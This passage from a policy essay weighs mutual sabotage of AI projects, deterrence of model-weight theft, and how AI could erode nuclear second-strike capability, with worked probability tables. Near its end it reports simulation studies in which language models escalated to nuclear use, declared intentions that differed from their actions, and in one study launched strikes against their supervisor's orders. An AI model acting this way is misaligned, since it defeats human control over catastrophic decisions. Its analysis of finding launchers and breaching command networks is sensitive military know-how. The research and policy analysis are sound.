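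MAIM, the first part of the strategy, is meant to restrain the major powers. The second part, nonproliferation, is aimed at terrorists and involves keeping track of chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. The third part, competitiveness, includes making advanced chips and drones at home and setting legal rules for AI agents. Hendrycks and colleagues would guard weights against terrorists and disloyal staff but not against the best state spies. Security against those spies could take years to achieve and would drive out foreign researchers. Chinese nationals alone make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies.

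Weaker security also keeps each side's projects visible and vulnerable to the other. For someone who prefers MAIM to an American race, the policies IAPS lists therefore include not pursuing security level 5, the highest standard for protecting model weights. Laboratories would need less secrecy and vetting, but a rival that can see a project well enough to judge it may also be able to steal from it.

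### Whether a rival's progress is visible

To deter a rival's AI project, a state must be able to detect it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that intelligence agencies would count chips and data centres but miss advances in algorithms. DeepSeek's efficiently trained R1 model, for instance, surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Monitoring is also hard because a dozen or more American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites, and progress may come in bursts. It could also provoke a crisis, because spying to judge a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its methods.

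Open research helps rivals assess each other's AI capabilities. American analysts can learn more by downloading and testing Chinese open-weight models than they would from satellite pictures. They lost some of that information when Alibaba kept its latest flagship model private, and Chinese analysts would likewise learn less if American laboratories published less.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least calls for transparency. The problem would indeed exist anyway, but an intelligence mistake does more harm under a policy of sabotaging whatever looks threatening.

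A second objection concerns how a state would obtain this transparency. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to activity it cannot see, yet it needs a credible threat to win the inspections. The essay suggests that states might have to threaten unrelated assets to gain access, which would amount to blackmail. A milder approach could start with limits on features already visible by satellite, such as a site's size and power supply, and negotiate for more from there.

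### Whether the line is clear

Hendrycks and Khoja say a recursion is the clearest act to forbid. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that a state could approach it in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Suppose AI does 40 per cent of a laboratory's research and its share rises by 3 points a month. AI would do all of the research after 20 months, without any one month's increase standing out.

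MIRI adds that a recursion is about the last point at which a state could respond. The same model can write ordinary software one day and design its successor the next. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers can also extend a model's abilities after training in ways they did not foresee, and a rival watching from abroad is even less likely to predict them.

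Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. IAPS makes a similar point about NATO. Russia does not know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot down one of its drones, but it would probably send more if it knew that NATO would never fire.

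In both examples, the response is uncertain, but everyone can see the event that would trigger it, whether a power grid fails or a drone crosses a border. But outsiders may not know when a laboratory's research stops needing people, and the laboratory may not be sure either. If the threat is vague as well, a cautious government cannot tell how to avoid an attack.

MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute that frontier models need. Such limits are easier to monitor and leave more time to respond, but they would also hold back medical research, business software and other uses of advanced AI. Where to draw the line depends partly on how fast a recursion would go. MIRI thinks a recursion could move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years before it produces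 superintelligence, which would be enough time to act.

### Whether sabotage would work, and for how long

MIRI expects sabotage to delay an AI project but not stop it, because developers watch training closely and can restore a saved version if the model is damaged. Even Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. MIRI's essay also gives a first-hand account of tabletop exercises in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them without stopping either.

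RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a related objection to physical attacks. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the hardware is concentrated in large sites and that powerful states could block its supply chains for months or years. A delay could also be enough to prevent a monopoly, since six months would remove most or all of the American lead in public models. However, the two rivals would then be evenly matched, which the race models suggest would make them harder to restrain than a clear leader and a laggard, so the race might still be dangerous.

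Rehman and his colleagues also point out that a state that gives up its project under threat loses about as much as one that suffers the attack. It might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. Suppose a successful project is worth 100, costs 10 to attempt, and is worth nothing if a rival sabotages it. If the state gets nothing for holding back, it should continue as long as

(1 − d) × 100 − 10 > 0

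where d is the chance that sabotage succeeds. Sabotage must therefore work more than 90 per cent of the time to deter it. The threshold falls if successful sabotage brings further punishment or if restraint brings a benefit:

| What the state can expect | Success rate above which sabotage deters it |
|---|---|
| Loss of the project only | 90% |
| Loss of the project and further punishment worth 30 | 69% |
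| Loss of the project only, but a benefit of 40 for holding back | 50% |
| Both the punishment and the benefit | 38% |

If a successful project were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold in the first row would rise to 99 per cent. This is why MIRI thinks MAIM would have to rely on broader punishment, which makes escalation more likely. The table also shows that rewarding restraint can deter a rival as much as punishing defiance.

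Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM could be useful even if it fails to stop a determined state. If rivals tie their threats to a recursion, the state may choose a safer method, and if it builds heavy defences instead, it will have less money for research. Refusing to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. These aims are reasonable, but they are more modest than the original paper's claim that a state bidding for dominance must expect rivals to disable its project before completion.

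### Whether rivals would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney think a threat of retaliation could deter the sabotage itself. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders planning to disable an American project might decide that nuclear war was a greater risk than American domination. Mazarr and his colleagues add that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could block it, so the threat of sabotage would fail when it was most needed.

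Rendall and colleagues think leaders might overcome their reluctance to attack a nuclear-armed rival if its AI were visibly improving itself. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but a war was already under way, so the attacks are weak evidence that a state would start one to stop an AI project.

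Threats of milder responses are much easier to believe. As Hendrycks and Khoja say, intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. They also expect governments to become more accepting of stronger measures as they grasp the danger, just as governments came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. For now, though, the responses with the best chance of stopping a project are also the hardest to believe.

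Another drawback of covert sabotage is that a laboratory may blame a software fault and not learn that it has crossed a line. Hendrycks and colleagues value covert sabotage partly because training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may not notice an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker. An attack does damage even if the attacker is never identified, and the general risk of sabotage may discourage investment, but a state cannot use an attack as a warning unless the victim recognises it as one.

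Oscar Delaney, in the IAPS essay, puts numbers on the argument, assuming that the United States leads:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. Raising each figure by 10 points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by 10 gives 15, so moderate changes to the estimates leave MAIM possible but unlikely. Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that MAIM is already the default is therefore too strong. Writing in 2025, MIRI also asked why there were no visible threats or sabotage beyond export controls if the logic already held.

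### What a state would gain by holding back

A threat gives a state little reason to stop if it expects to be attacked anyway, or expects its rival to race ahead once it has stopped. Delaney thinks a Chinese government frightened enough to sabotage American projects would probably limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. The harder problem is that if the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage despite the agreement, nobody could make it keep its earlier promises. It could train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor model without the same rule, but Delaney doubts that it would accept such strict limits.

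*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading state could reassure its rivals before that point. The state would only need to reduce their fear enough that they no longer considered war worthwhile. The paper treats restraint as one plausible option to weigh against others, without claiming that it is the best.

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, based on reassurance and resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one side total power. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming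 one. If they are right, promises not to attack might collapse when they were most needed. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change his conclusion.

The two approaches conflict most directly over protecting data centres. Frelinger and Mueller would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt, partly to deter conflict, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortified data centres could make a rival fear a bid for dominance. Both concerns have merit, because fortifying a site discourages attack once the work is finished but gives a rival a reason to attack before then. Governments could reduce the conflict by treating sites differently according to their use. Backup capacity for the AI that hospitals, banks and power companies use would protect the public without hiding a project in which AI builds more capable AI. Burying the largest training centres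 would alarm rivals much more, so governments should discuss it with them first.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each nuclear power can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. The two work differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts the response | A nuclear attack | A project that a rival considers too dangerous |
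| Main threat | Punishment after the act | Prevention of the act, with punishment possible later |
| Evidence when leaders decide | Signs of an attack | An estimate of what the project will produce |
| Need for a second-strike capability | Essential | None |
| Need to identify the attacker | Essential | None for causing damage, but necessary for a clear warning |
| Measure of success | Nobody uses nuclear weapons | States delay superintelligence until they have a more stable arrangement |

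Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, including clear lines, visible attacks and near-certain retaliation, and find that MAIM lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is a form of preemption and shouldn't be judged by the standards of retaliation. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

That answers the objections about second strikes but raises another. Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic that kept the nuclear peace. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both to stay ready to strike first. Strategists usually use "preemption" for an attack on an enemy that is about to strike. Stopping a project because it could make a rival too strong later is prevention, so the history of preventive attacks is a better guide to how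 it might go.

### What the record of preventive attack suggests

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied for RAND whether the approach of AGI could tempt states into war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well different preventive measures would work
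- how much those measures would cost
- how far leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports supporting evidence from RAND's exercises with officials and experts. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures.

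Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low. They also found that a state would be relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. The second finding partly reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which the state that is behind sabotages the leader. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might have less to fear from retaliation. Washington should therefore consider its own temptation to attack as well as Beijing's.

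The closest historical cases involve nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* finds that attacks on nuclear facilities have been fairly rare, although states have seriously considered them a number of times. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States thought about crippling China's programme but did not attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Prebeck's *Preventive Attack* examined cases including the Israeli raid and concluded that the United States should not depend on such attacks to stop proliferation.

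Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and neither did Iran when Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges. The United States and China both have them, so these cases offer little support for MAIM's physical attacks and somewhat more for covert sabotage. The Iraqi and Iranian facilities also had a narrow purpose, whereas an attack on a large data centre could disrupt hospitals and businesses unrelated to superintelligence.

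On RAND's four variables, the present danger looks low. The public models are months apart, sabotage might not work, and war between nuclear powers could be ruinous. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. This could change quickly if a state were seen using AI to build successively better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Such a power would have less reason to wait than China, which might still catch up.

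### An ambiguous data-centre expansion

Suppose state A's satellites show that state B is building a data centre three times larger than any it already has. A can see the building and its power lines but not what B plans to run there. B might need the space for ordinary customers, or it might be preparing a recursion, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence.

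Assume that an attack would cost A 100 through retaliation and has an even chance of stopping a bid for dominance. A bid that nobody stops would cost A 400. A could also investigate for a month and learn the truth, but there is a 10 per cent chance that by then it would be too late to stop a real bid. The costs to A are:

| A's choice | If B's expansion is ordinary | If it is a bid for dominance |
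|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 100 | 300 |
| Investigate for a month, then attack if necessary | 0 | 310 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 400 |

Attacking is better than doing nothing only if the chance of a bid is above 50 per cent. Most data centres serve ordinary customers, so A starts with an estimate of 5 per cent. It then learns that B's leading researchers have stopped publishing and that B is moving chips there from other sites. If each sign is four times as likely in a real bid as in an ordinary expansion, and the two are independent, the first raises the estimate to 17 per cent and the second to 46.

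At a probability of 46 per cent, A can expect to lose 191 by attacking, 183 by doing nothing and 142 by investigating. An attack would be wrong more often than right, even though A has seen two strong warning signs. The signs may not be independent, since a single policy of protecting trade secrets could explain both.

If A's leaders instead believed the loss from a successful bid would be 2,000, they would prefer attacking to doing nothing at any chance of a bid above 10 per cent. The first warning sign would then be enough, although it would be a false alarm 83 per cent of the time. Investigating would still be better than attacking unless the chance of missing the last opportunity to stop a real bid rose above 53 per cent. Whether A can wait therefore depends heavily on whether a recursion takes days or months, which is disputed. Retaliation matters just as much. If it caused a loss of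 1,000, attacking would be no better than doing nothing even if A were certain of a bid.

A should use the month to tell B what worries it and to ask for evidence that would separate the two explanations, such as power records or a limited visit. If the expansion is ordinary, B can easily show A its customer contracts. If B refuses, A should consider a bid somewhat more likely but not proven, because B might be protecting commercial or military secrets. A should also record in advance what evidence would lead it to act, since leaders under pressure may otherwise treat every new sign as confirmation of their fears.

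### Deterring theft and sabotage of AI systems

Governments also need to protect their own laboratories from theft and sabotage, which is a more familiar task than stopping a rival's research. Theft is a definite act, and the victim can respond afterwards with sanctions or other measures well short of war.

Gekker and colleagues note in their July 2026 security agenda that the United States still has no declared policy on how it would respond to theft or sabotage of AI systems. Private companies own most of the targets, and the government has made no clear commitment to protect them, so foreign governments may reasonably expect few consequences. The agenda's experts ranked a deterrence strategy first in importance, but it is not among their ten most cost-effective priorities because agreeing on it would require sustained work across many departments.

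Gekker and colleagues recommend a mostly classified document to guide decisions inside the government. They also recommend a short public version to warn foreign governments that attacks have consequences, without listing every response. Independent researchers could start by identifying gaps in existing law and working out which responses would be proportionate to the theft of model weights, damage to data centres, attacks on suppliers and coercion of staff. Only officials can then bring together the departments responsible for defence, intelligence, diplomacy, trade and sanctions, and no office is currently in charge of doing so.

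According to Gekker and colleagues, the US government can usually identify who is behind a major cyber operation, but finds it harder to produce convincing public proof. It should therefore decide in advance how confident it must be before expelling diplomats, imposing sanctions or taking stronger action, and what it will do when the accused state denies responsibility. Waiting for proof that persuades everyone would make its threat to retaliate less credible, but punishing the wrong state would damage that credibility for longer.

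Deterrence also works better alongside good security. Suppose stolen weights would be worth 100 to a foreign government, an attempt costs 5, and half of all attempts succeed, so an attempt is worth 45 on average. A 30 per cent chance of sanctions that cost 60 reduces this to 27, and the government still tries. If better security cut the success rate to 20 per cent, an attempt would still be worth 15 without the threat of sanctions, but with it the government would lose 3 on average.

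A public commitment also has risks. If a government names certain AI systems as vital, a rival learns which ones are worth attacking and may infer that they are vulnerable. If the government also demands secrecy from every laboratory, it will slow open research and make foreign governments more suspicious of the laboratories' work. The protected list should therefore be short, covering the weights of the most capable models and the sites that train or run them, and should leave out ordinary academic work. Companies with assets on the list would need to know what security the government expects of them and what help they will get after an attack.

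The United States would also have to decide how this policy fits with MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe one option, in which it would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden American projects and conceal their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear lines and an agreed escalation ladder. By making such a promise, the United States would discourage attacks on ordinary AI services, but it would also tell China that it could not safely interfere with an American bid for dominance. A government that wants to keep MAIM possible could instead promise firm punishment for theft and for attacks on ordinary services, and negotiate separately over the projects that China fears most.

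## How to keep nuclear deterrence stable as AI improves

The threat of nuclear retaliation can discourage many kinds of attack, including an attack on an AI project, but only if a state could still retaliate after suffering a nuclear first strike. A state that is sure of this second-strike capability has time to check whether an alarm is false. If AI let a rival find or disable its weapons, the state might launch early, give junior officers authority to launch, or build many more warheads.

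Second-strike capability also limits what a stronger state can demand. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state can win if it cares more about the outcome. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but little power to coerce it.

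Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to take away a rival's second strike: destroy all its weapons at once, cut the networks that carry its launch orders, or shoot down the missiles it fires back. AI might help with each. It could also put leaders under pressure to decide faster, which is dangerous even if every weapon is safe from attack.

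### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies depend mainly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and shipping noise drowns out. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites used to look for surface wakes. But the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and underwater drones have little endurance. A rival could also sabotage or jam sensors near its coast, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its real submarines close to home.

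These defences have not always kept up with detection. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Submarines could become similarly vulnerable again. An attacker would still need to find and destroy every submarine at the same moment, because a single survivor can carry as many as 200 warheads.

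Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because the United States probably collects more satellite and signals data than its analysts can read, and pictures from military parades can be used to train the AI. The main obstacle is that the trucks move. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour, analysts take 30 minutes to spot it, and a missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 60 kilometres. If one warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, covering that circle takes at least 400 warheads. Instant detection by AI would reduce the number to 100. If the missiles were also fired from a submarine ten minutes away, it would fall to about 11.

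Roads limit where a truck can go, and an attacker might redirect a missile in flight, so the real numbers could be much lower. But the area grows with the square of the launcher's speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it. Other countermeasures are just as simple, such as hiding launchers in tunnels or under netting, moving them at night or under cloud, and building decoys. A state could also attack the satellites in a crisis, though that would be provocative.

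### If an attacker finds most launchers, but not all

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of warheads that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

To be 95 per cent sure of destroying every launcher, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each one. If the defender also had two submarines with 50 warheads each, an average of 11 warheads would survive even if the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher and a 90 per cent chance of destroying each submarine.

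Real failures would probably be correlated. A search method might find every launcher nine times in ten and miss them all the tenth time because the rival had learned how to fool it. Ten warheads would still survive on average, but a perfect strike would be 90 per cent likely. The attacker could not find out beforehand whether its method's failures were independent or correlated, because it cannot rehearse the strike against the real targets.

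Decoys increase the number of warheads an attacker needs to target every launcher. If the attacker cannot tell 100 launchers from 400 decoys and aims two warheads at each target, it needs 1,000 warheads instead of 200.

Nuclear strategists disagree about whether it would be worth being able to destroy 90 per cent of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a strike. Most academic theorists think not, since the remaining 10 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons would devastate the United States. The US government has long pursued "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. This view makes improvements in AI more tempting to the United States and more alarming to its rivals, because each one seems to save lives even if a perfect strike stays out of reach.

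### Missile defence

Missile defences have less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. They might stop a single missile, but their success rate falls sharply against a large attack. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

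AI could help missile defenses predict trajectories better and tell warheads from decoys. But it would need data on rivals' missiles to learn the difference, and rivals have every reason to hide that data. They could also make the data misleading by changing how their missiles behave in tests. An attacker can also add decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors.

Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and Fearon suggests that states could smuggle small bombs into a rival's territory and hide them there. These responses would preserve deterrence but make the world more dangerous. But missile defences take years to build, and rivals can see them being built, so they have time to respond.

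### Breaking into command systems

American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. The physical parts are hard to destroy all at once, and some countries' bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Several states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to trigger a response if an attack killed its leaders.

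Cyberattacks are harder to assess. An intruder would probably need to stay inside a network for a long time, and the defender could discover the intrusion and mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. The intruder also cannot test its software on the real network. Fearon recommends stricter air-gapping (keeping a system disconnected from outside networks), which would block most remote attacks but not those carried out through bribed staff or tampered parts.

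Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the danger also depends on the network's layout. A state that routes everything through a few central hubs gives an enemy a reason to strike them first, though they are very hard to reach. Sensors and aircraft that serve both nuclear and conventional forces are another risk, because an attack on them meant to win a conventional battle can look like preparation for a nuclear one. Schneider considers false data the most dangerous and likely threat. If an intruder alters a few readings, operators may distrust everything they see, and a crew already on alert could mistake a fault for an attack. Complex algorithms make this worse because operators cannot easily check how the system reached its answer.

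Schneider's preferred remedy is redundancy. If an enemy has a 20 per cent chance of disabling a command hub, it has only a 0.8 per cent chance of disabling three independent ones. But if all three run the same flawed software, the chance is 20 per cent again. Backups therefore need different software, parts and communication links, which makes the network less efficient and more expensive. Hardening a single hub is cheaper, but nobody can prove that the defences will hold.

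### Whether a large AI lead could end mutual deterrence

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could undo the mutual vulnerability that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. Several modest advances might together be enough. Suppose an attacker destroys 90 per cent of a rival's 100 launchers, a cyberattack keeps half of the survivors from receiving orders, and missile defences stop 80 per cent of the warheads fired by the rest. On average, one warhead gets through, the same number as if the attacker had destroyed 99 per cent of the launchers and done nothing else. There is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one lands.

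Fearon and Winter-Levy both stress how much an attacker would have to get right the first time. The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further, arguing that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer and that AI will help states deceive one another. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that AI will have any single effect on deterrence. For example, faster and more autonomous weapons could make a threat of punishment more believable but also make it harder to promise that the punishment will stop if the opponent complies. Better intelligence could reduce misunderstandings, while secrecy about AI could create new ones.

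The sceptics are persuasive as long as AI improves slowly enough for rivals to respond, which they can do without equally good AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a jump from ordinary to superhuman AI within weeks or months could change their conclusion. Even then, new undersea sensors or missile defences would take time to build, and rivals would notice them. But software that made better use of existing satellite data might give no outward sign, so rivals might not know their launchers had become easier to find.

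Cyber capability can also improve quickly, as the sudden jump in results on the Zero Energy network showed. That jump is a good reason to look for flaws in nuclear networks now, although it does not prove that a model could reach a well-guarded nuclear system.

Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its odds of success. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will fire first. Precautions can add to that danger. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, submarines that avoid radio signals are harder to control, and extra warheads alarm the other side. AI could therefore make accidental war more likely even if deterrence holds.

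### A wargame about cyber weaknesses

Nobody has data on how leaders respond to cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second crisis, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

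The researchers randomly chose whether each team had a cyber weapon that could stop its neighbour from launching nuclear forces, and whether it was told that the neighbour had such a weapon against it. They described both weapons almost identically, as likely to work but for an unknown length of time.

| What the team was told | Nuclear alert in the first crisis | Used its cyber weapon in the second | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
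|---|---|---|---|
| It has a cyber weapon | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Both sides have one | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour has one | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither side has one | 28% | – | 0% |

Vulnerable teams in the game tended to hold back, some because they doubted that their weapons would work, although many theorists had expected the fear of losing control to make a state fire early. Teams with a cyber weapon became more aggressive, and some combined it with air strikes on the neighbour's nuclear forces. About 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans for the second crisis anyway, which suggests that players trusted such weapons more than they had reason to.

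Vulnerability led some teams to protect their ability to retaliate by automating it or by giving launch authority to lower-ranking commanders. One team told its commanders to launch after a successful attack on the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded.

The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is weak evidence, because it amounts to roughly three teams if the groups were about equal in size. The contrast between teams with and without a cyber weapon is more convincing. Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a weapon far more powerful than most states could expect to have. This strengthens their finding that fear did not cause early use, since even an extreme vulnerability did not lead to it. But a realistic weapon, with a smaller or less certain effect, might embolden leaders less than the one in the game did.

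The players also faced no live opponent and knew that nobody would die. Only 16 per cent had nuclear expertise. The game is therefore better evidence of which mistakes people tend to make than of how often leaders would make them. An AI system that finds a way into a rival's command network could encourage the same overconfidence, especially if it also estimates a high chance of success.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

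Armed forces are also starting to use language models to analyse information and suggest responses. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement and could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

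In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear move that an accident escalated.

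Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without a deadline, it lost every game and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of them. With a deadline, it won 75 per cent of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the scenarios may explain part of the change.

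The models' rate of nuclear use is far higher than the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the wargame's second crisis, but the two figures are not comparable because each human team wrote one plan, while the models had many turns in which to use nuclear weapons. If two sides each had a 9 per cent chance of using them on every turn, independently of earlier turns, 85 per cent of games would involve nuclear use within ten turns. Payne's instructions also rewarded winning territory and sometimes warned that an opportunity might not return.

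Payne cites a fairer comparison from 2024, in which Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Fujimoto and Benz describe two other studies. Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested tended to escalate, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. They found that better reasoning did not remove this risk.

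These studies show that models can escalate in simulations and that the wording of a task can matter a great deal. They give no reliable estimate of how a model would behave in a real crisis, and developers have since replaced the models in Payne's games. Payne says that nobody proposes letting a language model decide on nuclear war, but a model's advice might still influence an officer who has minutes to read it. Armed forces should therefore test every model that might give such advice on the same crisis with and without a deadline, and reject it if its advice changes sharply without a good military reason.

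### Human control, separate systems and more time

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a useful political signal but not a treaty. It had no agreed definitions or means of verification, and Biden left office two months later, so its value now depends on what each government chooses to do. Lonergan notes that the two countries have struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* argues that nuclear-armed states should begin with a formal commitment and discuss how each will put the principle into practice.

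A commitment to human control should cover early warning as well as the final order to launch. A president who makes the final decision but sees only an AI-generated warning may have little real control. An article in Foreign Affairs argues that humans must keep control of early-warning systems until engineers can stop AI from inventing facts or mistaking false signals for real ones.

Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. An alarm is then real about 0.1 per cent of the time. If a second, independent system with the same error rate also raises an alarm, the chance that the attack is real rises to 50 per cent. If both systems rely on the same AI model, their agreement may add almost no evidence. States should therefore keep at least one source of warning that does not depend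 on the model, and let officers see its readings directly.

The wargame suggests that a promise of human control will be weakest when leaders fear losing their command system, because automatic retaliation then looks attractive. Secure backups for that system make the promise easier to keep, and they benefit each state whether or not its rival has them too.

Separating nuclear from conventional command systems would make conventional attacks less likely to look like nuclear ones. But Fujimoto and Benz report that the Pentagon intends to connect nuclear command to a wider network, in which AI helps commanders make sense of information from every part of the armed forces. Sharing satellites and radios saves money and can speed up decisions, but it gives an enemy more reasons to attack equipment that nuclear forces need. A separate network needs spare hubs and links, since a small one without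 backups would be easier to disable. If full separation costs too much, the warning sensors and the links that carry launch orders should be separated first.

How long leaders have to decide depends mainly on whether their forces can survive an attack. A leader with enough submarines at sea can wait to see whether an alarm is real, while one who relies on missiles in fixed silos may feel forced to fire them within the half-hour before they are hit. AI can help if it analyses warnings faster and leaders use the minutes saved to check them, but not if the armed forces respond by shortening the deadline. Written procedures could guard against this by requiring confirmation from independent sensors and a set period for consultation, even when the software reports high confidence.

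## How to agree on limits, verify them and handle incidents

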